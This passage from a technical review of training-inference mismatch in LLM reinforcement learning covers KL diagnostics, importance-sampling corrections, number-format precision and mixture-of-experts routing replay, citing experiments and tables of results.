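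$$K_1(\rho)=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3(\rho)=(\rho-1)-\log\rho$$

With recomputation, the trainer calculates the ratio from two training-engine probabilities, so the ratio doesn't reflect the gap between the training and sampling engines. At the first update on a batch, both estimates are zero, however much the two engines' probabilities differ.

Another weakness of $K_1$ is that its values can cancel, because they are positive for tokens that have become less likely and negative for tokens that have become more likely. For ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, the values are −0.095 and +0.105, which average 0.005. In the recomputation run, $K_1$ was even lower than in the healthy VeXact run. $K_3$ is never negative, so its values cannot cancel, but it also failed to reveal the problem because it used the same ratio.

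The average of $-\delta_t$ over the sampled tokens, which Lu calls vllm-kl, does respond. It measures how far apart the two engines' probabilities are at the same weights, so it is not one of the KL curves that training libraries usually log. Lu reports that a spike in vllm-kl often precedes a collapse. To compute it, a team has to save the sampling engine's probabilities, which a trainer that uses recomputation would otherwise not need.

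A team can monitor the mismatch without changing how it trains. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, the documentation page of a training library, describes an option that only logs the diagnostics. One of them is the effective sample size. It starts from the ratio $w=\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}/\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}$ for each sample, which is 1 when the engines agree:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}$$

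If 99 of 100 samples have a ratio of 1 and the last has a ratio of 10, the effective sample size is about 60% of the actual sample size. That single extreme disagreement reduces statistical precision as much as discarding 40 samples.

### The bias depends on whether a rollout did well or badly

A mismatch that was pure noise would make the updates less precise, but it would not push them consistently in one direction. To see whether it did, the VeXact researchers split the tokens into those with positive and those with negative advantage. They then measured each token's contribution to the loss, minus the part that is there even when the ratio is 1:

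$$C(\rho_t)=-(\rho_t-1)\hat A_t$$

For tokens that clipping does not affect, this quantity has the same gradient as the ordinary loss. The two ways of computing the ratio therefore differ by

$$C(\rho^{\text{train}}_t)-C(\rho^{\text{samp}}_t)=\rho^{\text{train}}_t\,(e^{\delta_t}-1)\,\hat A_t$$

These differences don't average out, because the sampling engine generates the data and more often samples tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the training engine does. The average of $\delta_t$ over sampled tokens is therefore below zero, and $e^{\delta_t}-1$ is usually below zero too. Multiplying by the advantage then shifts the contribution down for tokens from successful rollouts and up for tokens from failed ones.

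In a group of four rollouts with one success, the advantage is +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Suppose that the current model gives a token the same probability as the sampling engine did, and that $\delta_t$ is −0.1. The ratio based on the sampling engine is 1, so the token contributes nothing. The ratio based on the training engine is 1.105, as if the token had already become 10% more likely. The token then contributes −0.18 if the rollout succeeded and +0.06 if it failed, and its gradient is 10% too large in either case. Clipping doesn't help, because 1.105 is well within the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

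The measurements agreed with this in direction. In the vLLM run, the contributions based on the sampling engine stayed near zero, while those based on the training engine split by the sign of the advantage, with the larger upward shift on tokens with negative advantage. In the VeXact run, the two sets were the same. The researchers conclude that recomputation skews the updates from the start, and that the errors build up for a long time before they show up in any KL estimate.

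### Why the correct denominator isn't enough

Bypass removes this error by using the probability with which the token was actually sampled, but the runs that used it still failed. The researchers attribute the failures to the gradient, which the trainer still computes from the training engine's probabilities. Some of the resulting weight changes raise a token's probability only under that engine's particular rounding, so part of the intended improvement disappears when the system copies the new weights to the inference engine.

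They tested the idea on the first ten steps of a run with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After each update, they recomputed the log-probabilities of the tokens from earlier rollouts. The update should have made tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The probability moved in the wrong direction for 17.3% of the tokens with vLLM and for none with VeXact.

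The second figure is surprisingly clean, because all tokens share the same weights and an update that helps one token can hurt another even when the arithmetic is exact. The test supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, since it covered only ten steps on an easy dataset and didn't measure how much the misdirected tokens contributed to the later decline. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, arguing that the real objective of training is the model as it behaves in the inference engine.

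The VeXact researchers write that the optimiser "exploits numerical artifacts", but this is not reward hacking, because the verifier gives no extra reward for it and the reward goes down.

### Correcting for the mismatch

Bit-for-bit agreement is slow to run and hard to maintain, so most teams accept the mismatch and try to correct for it. The standard tool is importance sampling. Suppose a trainer wants the average of some quantity $f$ over outputs from distribution $\pi$, but has samples only from another distribution, $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

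$$\sum_y \pi(y)f(y)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)$$

so the trainer can average over the samples it has, as long as it multiplies each by the weight $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. Here $\pi$ is the training engine's distribution and $\mu$ the sampling engine's. For a single token the weight is $w_t=e^{\delta_t}$. A token that the sampling engine chose with probability 0.25, and to which the training engine gives 0.20, gets a weight of 0.8.

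The exact weight of a whole rollout is the product of the weights of all its tokens, which can become enormous. Let $\chi^2$ be the average of $(w_t-1)^2$. If the tokens were independent, the average squared weight of a rollout with $T$ tokens would be $(1+\chi^2)^T$. When token weights typically deviate from 1 by 3%, $\chi^2$ is about 0.001, and the average squared weight of a 2,000-token rollout is about 7. When they deviate by 10%, the average squared weight is about 400 million, and one or two rollouts would determine the entire update.

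A trainer can avoid the product by weighting each token separately, but this doesn't correct for the text before the token, which also came from the inference engine. Li and Liu (2025), who also worked on the ByteDance post, showed that the resulting bias can grow with the square of the rollout's length. They consider this bias tolerable when the two distributions differ only by a few weight updates, which clipping can limit, but not when the engines themselves disagree substantially.

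Practical methods compromise between the two errors. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* introduced truncated importance sampling for this problem, which weights each token but caps the weight:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TIS}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(w_t,\tau_{\text{tok}})\;\mathcal L_{\text{clip}}(\rho^{\text{train}}_t,\hat A_t)$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{clip}}$ is the negative of the clipped objective, and the VeXact researchers set the cap $\tau_{\text{tok}}$ to 2. The method works because $w_t\,\rho^{\text{train}}_t=\rho^{\text{samp}}_t$, so below the cap the weight turns the wrong ratio into the right one. Clipping still acts on $\rho^{\text{train}}_t$, which measures only how far the model has moved since the batch began.

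Sequence rejection discards entire rollouts. The trainer adds up a mismatch score over all tokens and keeps the rollout only if the total is small:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rej}}=\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}K(q_t)\le\tau_{\text{seq}}\Big]\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal L_{\text{clip}}(\rho^{\text{samp}}_t,\hat A_t)$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is either $K_1$ or $K_3$. The signal $q_t$ can be the engine gap $w_t$ or the ratio $\rho^{\text{samp}}_t$, which also includes the model's own movement. The threshold $\tau_{\text{seq}}$ was 0.001. As written, this is very strict, because one token with $\delta_t=0.05$ adds 0.0013 to a $K_3$ total and would disqualify a rollout of any length, unless the software averages over tokens instead of summing them.

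| Variant | Signal for rejecting rollouts | Token weights capped at 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection by policy movement | $\rho^{\text{samp}}_t$ | No | Lower reward than rejection by engine gap |
| Rejection by engine gap | $w_t$ | No | Higher reward, but further from VeXact than the combination |
| Truncation plus rejection by engine gap | $w_t$ | Yes | Tracked VeXact closely |

Combining truncation with rejection by engine gap worked best, and using $K_1$ or $K_3$ for the score made little difference. The researchers think the damage has two sources: a few tokens with extreme disagreements, which truncation limits, and rollouts that accumulate many small disagreements, which only rejection can catch. Rejecting by policy movement did worse because clipping already controls that movement.

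Many developers use corrections of this kind. VeRL, the training library on which VeXact is built, includes several, and Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a version of their rejection rule. As Lu describes it, the DeepSeek version divides the total by the rollout's length, so that it doesn't systematically discard long answers, and rejects only rollouts with negative advantage. The model can still learn from a rollout that scored well even if the engines disagree about it, but pushing the model away from a failed rollout on which they disagree badly may do harm.

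These methods work on text that has already been generated, and they can discard useful rollouts. Their thresholds are also hard to set. A team can compare the reward from different settings, but without a zero-mismatch reference it can't tell how much damage from the mismatch remains.

### Mismatch without collapse

Other experiments show that the same kind of mismatch can be fairly harmless. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the developers of vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan made the two match exactly. They checked every kernel used to compute a token's probability, copied vLLM's fast operations into TorchTitan and wrote the code for their gradients. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K for 100 steps, alternating sampling and training on one machine.

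The KL divergence between the engines was exactly 0 throughout. A run that used different kernels didn't collapse in those 100 steps, but it needed more steps to learn and reached a lower reward. The matched run was 2.4 times slower. The developers warn that the two engines still have separate copies of the model code, so a small change to either copy would bring the mismatch back.

Using the same number format in both engines is a less demanding way to remove part of the gap. Some teams sample in an 8-bit format for speed and train in a 16-bit one, and *AIS* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can cause a collapse on reasoning benchmarks. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025), by the developers of SGLang, another inference engine, found that using 8-bit arithmetic on both sides removed the mismatch due to the format. Other teams have switched both engines to FP16, a more precise 16-bit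 format.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K using GRPO, with and without corrections. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had lost more than half of its training reward in the vLLM run with REINFORCE. They tested each model on five sets of math problems and ran each setting with three seeds. The table gives the average accuracy over the five sets, in percent, with the standard deviation between seeds.

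| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 35.83 ± 1.08 | 68.26 ± 0.27 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 ± 1.21 | 35.47 ± 0.34 | 68.72 ± 0.30 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 31.40 ± 2.47 | 36.02 ± 0.51 | 69.14 ± 0.30 |
| Calibrated caps | 34.78 ± 0.25 | 37.16 ± 0.73 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

All three models improved on average even without a correction, so mismatch alone doesn't guarantee a collapse. Several differences could explain the contrast with the VeXact experiments. Grade-school problems need much shorter answers than competition problems, and mismatch accumulates with length. Qwen3-30B-A3B already solved 95% of the GSM8K test problems before training, which left little to reinforce. The runs also appear to have been short. Yu and colleagues measured a trained model at step 86,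 while the vLLM run with the 30-billion-parameter model began to degrade only after step 280, so a run that looks healthy after 100 steps may still collapse later.

### When the correction causes the collapse

Yu and colleagues also found that a badly designed correction can do more damage than the mismatch. They start from an exact formula for the token weight. Let $p$ be the training engine's probability for the token, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between the two engines' log-odds, where the odds of a token are $p/(1-p)$. Then

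$$w=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Their measurements showed that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on how confident the model is. The weight does depend on confidence. If the odds differ by a factor of 3, a token with $p=0.95$ gets a weight of 1.10, while one with $p=0.10$ gets 2.8. A fixed cap of 2 would cut the second weight and leave the first alone, although the odds differ by the same factor for both. Fixed caps therefore mostly affect tokens the model is unsure about.

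The calibrated method applies the same limit to $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every token, which caps the weight at $1+\lambda(1-p)$. With the default $\lambda$ of 2.3, the cap is 1.12 for the confident token and 3.07 for the unsure one, and neither weight is cut. This method had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over the best alternative was sometimes no larger than the variation between seeds. The comparison also comes from the paper that proposed the method.

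In their tests on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, three corrections did much worse than leaving the mismatch uncorrected, which gave an average accuracy of 30.99%. The untrained model scored 28.93%. A fixed cap of 1.13 altered about as many tokens as the calibrated caps (4.3% compared with 3.8%), but accuracy fell to 8.88%. A cap of 1 gave 8.75%, and adding a lower limit on the weights to the calibrated method gave 6.01%. If a run collapses after an engineer adds a correction, it therefore makes sense to suspect the correction before the verifier.

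In some of these runs, the damage also varied widely between seeds. With the cap of 1.13, accuracy on GSM8K averaged 15% with a standard deviation of 17 points. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that in long runs, masking or clipping extreme samples can itself end in a catastrophic collapse, and that a smaller learning rate keeps the mismatch low.

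## Number formats: a trivial task that training fails to solve

A stalled run on competition math is hard to diagnose, because the remaining problems may be too difficult for the model or the verifier may be wrong. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) describe a run that stalled on a task where neither can be the cause. They had extended TRL, Hugging Face's training library, with a version of GRPO that samples and trains at the same time, and they wanted the simplest possible test for it.

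The reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer. The best policy ends every answer immediately, using a single token for a reward of −1. No exploit is possible, because the task is only to give short answers. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, began with answers of about 100 tokens, and the researchers expected any working algorithm to learn the task within a handful of steps. With the default settings, the model learned almost nothing in 100 steps.

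Those settings caused a training-inference mismatch because the training engine computed in 32-bit FP32, while the sampling engine, vLLM, computed in 16-bit BF16.

### Bits for range and bits for precision

A computer stores a number in a form like scientific notation, such as 1.375 × 2⁵. Some bits hold the exponent, which determines how large or small the number can be. Others hold the digits after the point, called the mantissa, which determine how close together two distinct numbers can be. BF16 and FP16 both use one bit for the sign but divide the other 15 differently.

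| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 × 10⁴ | 1.00098 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32, so tiny gradients don't round to zero, and most developers use it for pretraining. FP16 is eight times more precise than BF16 but has a much smaller range, so trainers that use it usually multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by that factor afterwards, which is called loss scaling.

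Suppose the exact probability of a token is 0.0001, so its log-probability is −9.2103. BF16 numbers of this size are 0.0625 apart, and the nearest one is −9.1875. If the training engine uses the exact value and the sampling engine the rounded one, the policy ratio is

$$\rho=e^{-9.2103-(-9.1875)}=e^{-0.0228}\approx 0.977$$

although the weights haven't changed and the ratio should be 1. FP16 numbers of this size are 0.0078 apart, the nearest is −9.2109, and the ratio is 1.0006.

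Real engines often compute the final log-probability in higher precision, but they round inside the earlier matrix multiplications, and the rounding errors accumulate over the model's 28 layers. In the stalled run, the log-probabilities from FP32 and BF16 arithmetic differed by 0.076 on average, and by as much as 3 for some tokens. The gap was about 50 times larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

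### Which settings learned

In the stalled run, the mean reward stayed between −101 and −96. When the researchers switched the training engine's matrix multiplications to BF16 as well, the reward rose from −109 to −20 in the same 100 steps. They tried seven combinations of settings:

| Stored weights | Training arithmetic | Sampling arithmetic | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
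| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |

In the first two rows, lowering the precision of the training arithmetic fixed the run because it then matched the sampling engine's precision. TRL's older trainer, which alternates between sampling and training, gave the same pattern, so the new asynchronous code was not at fault. Dirhoussi and colleagues conclude that training fails exactly when the two engines' precisions differ and the learning rate is too small to make up for it. The sixth row doesn't fit that rule, since training failed even though both engines used BF16, and the researchers treat it as a separate fault.

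### Clipping that responds to rounding error

The asynchronous trainer takes the denominator of the policy ratio from the sampling engine, so a difference between the two engines' log-probabilities can push the ratio past the clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 even when the model hasn't changed. Dirhoussi and colleagues call this phantom clipping. In their example, a token with positive advantage has a log-probability 0.25 higher in the training engine than in the sampling engine. Its ratio is $e^{0.25}=1.28$, as if training had already made it 28% more likely, so it gets no gradient.

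At step 3, when the model had barely changed, the trainer clipped 13.5% of tokens in the stalled run and 1.0% in the run with matching formats. At step 5, rounding error alone had pushed 17.2% of tokens outside the clipping bounds. Not all of those tokens lost their gradient, because that also depends on the sign of the advantage. The exact share outside the bounds is also uncertain, since in another diagnostic run with the same settings, only 13.3% of tokens had a ratio off by more than 10% at step 10.

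The researchers first suspected that the gap distorted the advantages, giving some tokens too much weight and others too little. They tested this by changing only how the stalled run used the ratio:

| Change to the stalled run | Mean reward over the last five steps |
|---|---|
| None | −92 to −118 |
| Clipping parameter raised from 0.2 to 10 | −23 to −44 |
| Clipped product used only as a fixed weight on each token's gradient | −8 to −11 |
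| Same, with the average weight subtracted | −25 to −38 |

The second row is the strongest evidence for phantom clipping. The rounding error was still in the ratio and the gradient, but almost no token reached the clipping bounds, and the model learned about as well as with matching formats (−28 to −44). Setting the ratio to 1 for every token also restored learning, as did computing it from an extra BF16 pass through the model. Both changes kept the FP32 gradients, so the gradients were not the problem.

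Some of these repairs would be risky on a harder task. With the ratio set to 1, the KL divergence from the sampling policy reached 8.5, but it stayed below 0.9 in the run with matching formats. The researchers recommend FP16 in both engines, or BF16 arithmetic in both with the weights stored in FP32.

The same rounding error does little harm in pretraining, where the text is fixed and one poor update doesn't affect the next batch. In reinforcement learning, a model that doesn't improve keeps producing the same kind of rollouts, so the trainer keeps making the same poor updates.

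### Updates too small to change a weight

In the sixth row, the weights themselves were in BF16. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078, so adding an update of 0.000001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Trainers usually avoid this by keeping an FP32 copy of the weights, where small changes can add up.

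The sampling engine still receives weights rounded to BF16. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.1 needs about 390 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes, and a weight of 0.01 needs about 39. In the Hugging Face runs, fewer than 1% of the rounded weights changed after the first step.

Gao and Gao (2026) estimate in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that the sampling engine can lag 50 to 150 steps behind the FP32 copy. Switching the training arithmetic to BF16, as Hugging Face recommends, doesn't remove this lag, because both engines then work from the same rounded weights. The policy ratio therefore stays near 1 and doesn't reveal the lag.

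The lag appeared in a test on 64 logic puzzles. A model that sampled in FP32 went from 17% to 84% accuracy after one update, while a BF16 version was still at 19% after three. In a longer run with Muon, a different optimiser, accuracy on held-out puzzles rose from 12% to only 22% in about 20 steps and eventually reached about 91%. Rounding can therefore produce a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, the same pattern an exploit produces as it spreads.

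The proposed remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the exact value. With this method and the same rounded weights in the training and sampling engines, the Muon run reached 79% accuracy in about 20 steps. The gains were smaller on most other tasks, and many comparisons used a single seed.

*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from mismatch by making the two engines agree bit for bit. BF16 still learned more slowly than FP16. After the first four updates, 9.2% of the FP16 weights had changed, compared with 1.2% of the BF16 weights. Stochastic rounding closed the gap in learning speed on models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Doubling the BF16 learning rate also closed it on the smallest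 model, but that model then drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point.

### FP16 as a general remedy

Months before the Hugging Face experiment, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, had argued that BF16 was the root cause of the mismatch and that switching both engines to FP16 nearly eliminated it. They first checked that the format makes little difference to how well a fixed model answers questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored about 30% on the AIME 2024 competition in BF16, 31% in FP16 and 28% in FP32. But the mismatch over a whole rollout was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

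They then built a training set on which a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy. The untrained model attempted each problem in the MATH dataset 40 times, and they kept the 1,460 problems it solved 20% to 80% of the time. An algorithm passed if its training accuracy settled above a high threshold, such as 95%. They ran the test in two training libraries, VeRL and Oat.

| Format and method | Highest training accuracy | Collapsed? |
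|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Yes |
| BF16, GRPO with capped token weights | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Yes |
| BF16, GRPO with whole-rollout correction | 95% | No, but it learned slowly |
| FP16, plain policy gradient with importance weights | 99% | No |

In FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. FP16 also did better than BF16 with a mixture-of-experts model, a larger model of 14 billion parameters, and OctoThinker-3B, a relative of Llama, which became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16. In another experiment, training in BF16 and sampling in FP32 was stable, but sampling was nearly three times slower. Hugging Face's stalled run used the reverse arrangement. The outcomes may have differed because standard GRPO, as Qi and colleagues define it, computes both probabilities in the policy ratio with the training engine, so the first update on a batch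 can't cause phantom clipping.

### Where the evidence disagrees

*Beyond Precision*, the learning-rate study from February 2026, tried FP16 on its own collapsing runs, and they collapsed in a similar way. Lowering the learning rate partway through training prevented the collapse, and the paper concludes that the instability is not merely a precision problem.

Neither study tested why their results differ. They used different models and problems, and they also used different hardware. Qi and colleagues ran their solvable-problem test on A100 chips, for which Lu reports the largest mismatch, while the learning-rate study used H100s. BF16 may therefore have performed worse in Qi and colleagues' test than it would have on newer hardware.

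Later experiments suggest that BF16 doesn't cause a collapse by itself. Nazemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 1,460 problems, and their BF16 run collapsed only when vLLM's compiler optimisations were on. Turning them off lengthened each step by less than 2%. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) kept BF16 and changed only where the training engine rounds, to match the sampling engine in three parts of the model. This prevented the collapse in four Qwen models, even though other numerical differences remained.

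*Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, reports a test with Qwen3-4B in which using FP16 instead of BF16 reduced the average log-probability gap from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The reward turned positive after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03, so BF16 only delayed learning in that test.

When Nazemi and colleagues used FP16 to train a 397-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks, values often exceeded the format's range, even with a small loss scale. The trainer skips the update each time this happens, which wastes the rollouts.

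### Testing with a known best score

An engineer who sees a plateau on a real task can run the one-token task with the same software, using only a 0.6-billion-parameter model and about 100 steps. A flat curve on that task can't come from a flaw in the reward or a lack of ability. The test should use the same number formats and learning rate as the real run, because raising the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ hid both faults in the Hugging Face experiment.

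Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a system could pass and still collapse on problems that need thousands of tokens. Mismatch builds up over long rollouts, but the answers in this test are short and get shorter as the model learns.

The 1,460 solvable problems are a more demanding test because the model has to reason at length, and the best possible score is still known. On an ordinary dataset, a run that levels off at 84% may have solved everything the model can solve, but here the untrained model had already solved each problem in at least 8 of 40 attempts.

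## Numerical error at single tokens and in mixture-of-experts models

In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error in the seventh digit can make the two engines assign very different probabilities to a token, because it can change which parts of the model process the token.

### How rounding changes a token's route

For each token, a router in a mixture-of-experts layer computes a score $s_i$ for every sub-network, or expert, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring ones and ignores the rest. The layer's output is a weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

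$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}},\qquad y=\sum_i g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $E_i$ is expert $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the router selected that expert and 0 otherwise.

Suppose $K$ is 2, expert 7 scores 2.0, and experts 4 and 5 score 1.5002 and 1.5001 in the sampling engine. The router selects 7 and 4, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If rounding in the training engine raises expert 5's score to 1.5003, the router selects 7 and 5 instead. An error of 0.0002 has changed which expert supplies 38% of the output. In a dense model, where every token passes through all the weights, an error of that size would change the output only slightly. The altered output is also the next layer's input, so the next router may switch experts too.

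Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the inference and training engines choose different experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 math problems in SGLang, then ran the resulting text, about 20 million tokens, through Megatron, a training engine. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense model Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed between the engines by more than a factor of 2 were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

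### Replaying the sampling engine's routes

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose is rollout routing replay, or R3. While the sampling engine writes a rollout, it records which experts each router selected for each token. The training engine then uses those selections in place of its own:

$$g_i^{\text{replay}}=\frac{I_i^{\text{samp}}\,e^{s_i^{\text{train}}}}{\sum_j I_j^{\text{samp}}\,e^{s_j^{\text{train}}}}$$

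The training engine takes only the choice of experts from the sampling engine and computes the routing scores itself, so gradients still reach the router and training can change it. If a rollout has several turns, the sampling engine stores the selections alongside its cache of earlier text so it doesn't have to recompute them at each turn.

Replay halved the KL divergence between the engines to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value. On four mixture-of-experts models, it cut the share of tokens with a more than twofold disagreement by a factor of 10 to 90.

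The training runs used 2,048 rollouts per step, each up to 30,720 tokens long, for up to 180 steps. They started either from the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B or from a copy that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. One comparison method was GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which clips a single policy ratio for each whole rollout, whereas GRPO clips each token's ratio separately. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of math problems at each run's best checkpoint.

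| Starting model | Updates per step | Method | Best accuracy (%) | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with replay | 68.1 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None |
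| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 69.2 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | None |

These are peak scores, so they understate the damage in the runs that collapsed. Adding truncated importance sampling to replay gave slightly lower accuracy than replay alone, perhaps because replay left little to correct.

The mismatch also grew during training. In the GRPO run that collapsed at step 60, the share of tokens with a more than twofold disagreement passed 10% after the collapse, while in the runs with replay it stayed below 0.01%. Training also collapsed without replay and stayed stable with it in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and in a software engineering task. In the software engineering task, plain GRPO reached 31.8% on the SWE-bench Verified test set before collapsing at about step 90, while the run with replay reached 38.6%.

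Ma and colleagues froze the routers' weights to test whether training was damaging the routers themselves, and the model still collapsed at around step 120. They infer that the damage spreads through the whole model. A frozen router can also choose different experts in the two engines, because its inputs still differ by rounding error.

### Where replay helps less

Replay doesn't make the two engines identical. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the values inside the model and the weights on the selected experts can still differ, and that better results with replay do not establish a unique causal path from routing to instability.

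Some runs don't need replay. *Relax* reports a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B in two training systems, each with and without replay. Replay reduced the gap in log-probabilities by about 38%, but all four runs followed the same reward curve. The slowdown differed much more between systems than the benefit did, with replay lengthening each step by 32% in one system and 1.9% in the other. Ma and colleagues measured a 3.45% slowdown in their own setup.

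The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, reports that when the rest of the setup is sound, small differences between engines usually show up as slow learning, plateaus or trouble at high learning rates, and seldom as an immediate collapse. Replay made previously unstable high learning rates usable. A plateau in a mixture-of-experts run may therefore have a numerical cause.

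One drawback of replay is that it trains a slightly different model from the one the developers will use. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that the goal is to improve the model as it behaves when its routers choose freely, but replay computes each token's probability with those choices fixed. They distinguish R3 from an older form of replay, which records the routes when the training engine recomputes the old probabilities. The older form leaves the first update on each batch unbiased but doesn't correct the mismatch between engines.

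*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in terms of gradients. An expert that the router doesn't select for a token gets no direct gradient from that token. If the current router would choose expert 5 but replay forces expert 4, the token trains expert 4 instead of expert 5. This mismatch may not show up in token probabilities, which are identical if the two experts produce the same output.

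Their alternative keeps the training engine's routes and discards the rollouts on which the engines disagree most. For each layer, they compare how often each expert appears over the whole rollout in the two engines, then average the differences over layers to get a score. They drop the 8% of rollouts with the highest scores, ranking each rollout against others of similar length. The score can miss some disagreements because the totals don't change if one token switches from expert 4 to expert 5 and another switches from 5 to 4.

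The studies disagree on how replay compares with truncated importance sampling. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, replay won. Jin and colleagues trained the same model family with one update per batch and got the opposite order:

| Method | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 96.6 |
| With replay | 63.0 | 74.9 | 65.4 | 97.6 |
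| With truncated importance sampling | 66.1 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 98.2 |
| With truncated importance sampling and filtering | 73.9 | 78.5 | 72.4 | 97.8 |

Zheng and colleagues offer a possible reconciliation, based on experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They found that a plain policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable method when the trainer makes one update per batch. With several updates, replay and clipping are both necessary, because each update can change the routes. This fits the results of Jin and colleagues, but not the table from Ma and colleagues, where truncated importance sampling collapsed at step 105 with one update per batch. Zheng's and Ma's groups used different starting models and training problems, and either could explain the difference.

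### A term nobody wrote into the objective

The mismatch grew steadily in these runs, although rounding error should not get worse during training when the software and chips stay the same and the sampling engine gets fresh weights at every step. Dong and colleagues propose an explanation they call objective-level hacking, in which the mismatch changes what the trainer optimises, and the altered objective pushes the model towards still more mismatch.

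Their argument starts from one token's contribution to the GRPO objective, without clipping:

$$X_{i,t}=\frac{\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i}{G\,T_i}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the policy ratio of token $t$ in rollout $i$, $\hat A_i$ the rollout's advantage, $T_i$ its length and $G$ the group size. The intended objective $J$ is the average of the sum of these terms over text that the training engine would sample. The text actually comes from the sampling engine. Importance sampling converts one average into the other, using the token weight $w=\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}/\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}$ from the earlier discussion of corrections:

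$$J'=\mathbb E_{\text{samp}}\Big[\sum_{i,t}X_{i,t}\Big]\approx\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_{i,t}\frac{X_{i,t}}{w_{i,t}}\Big]$$

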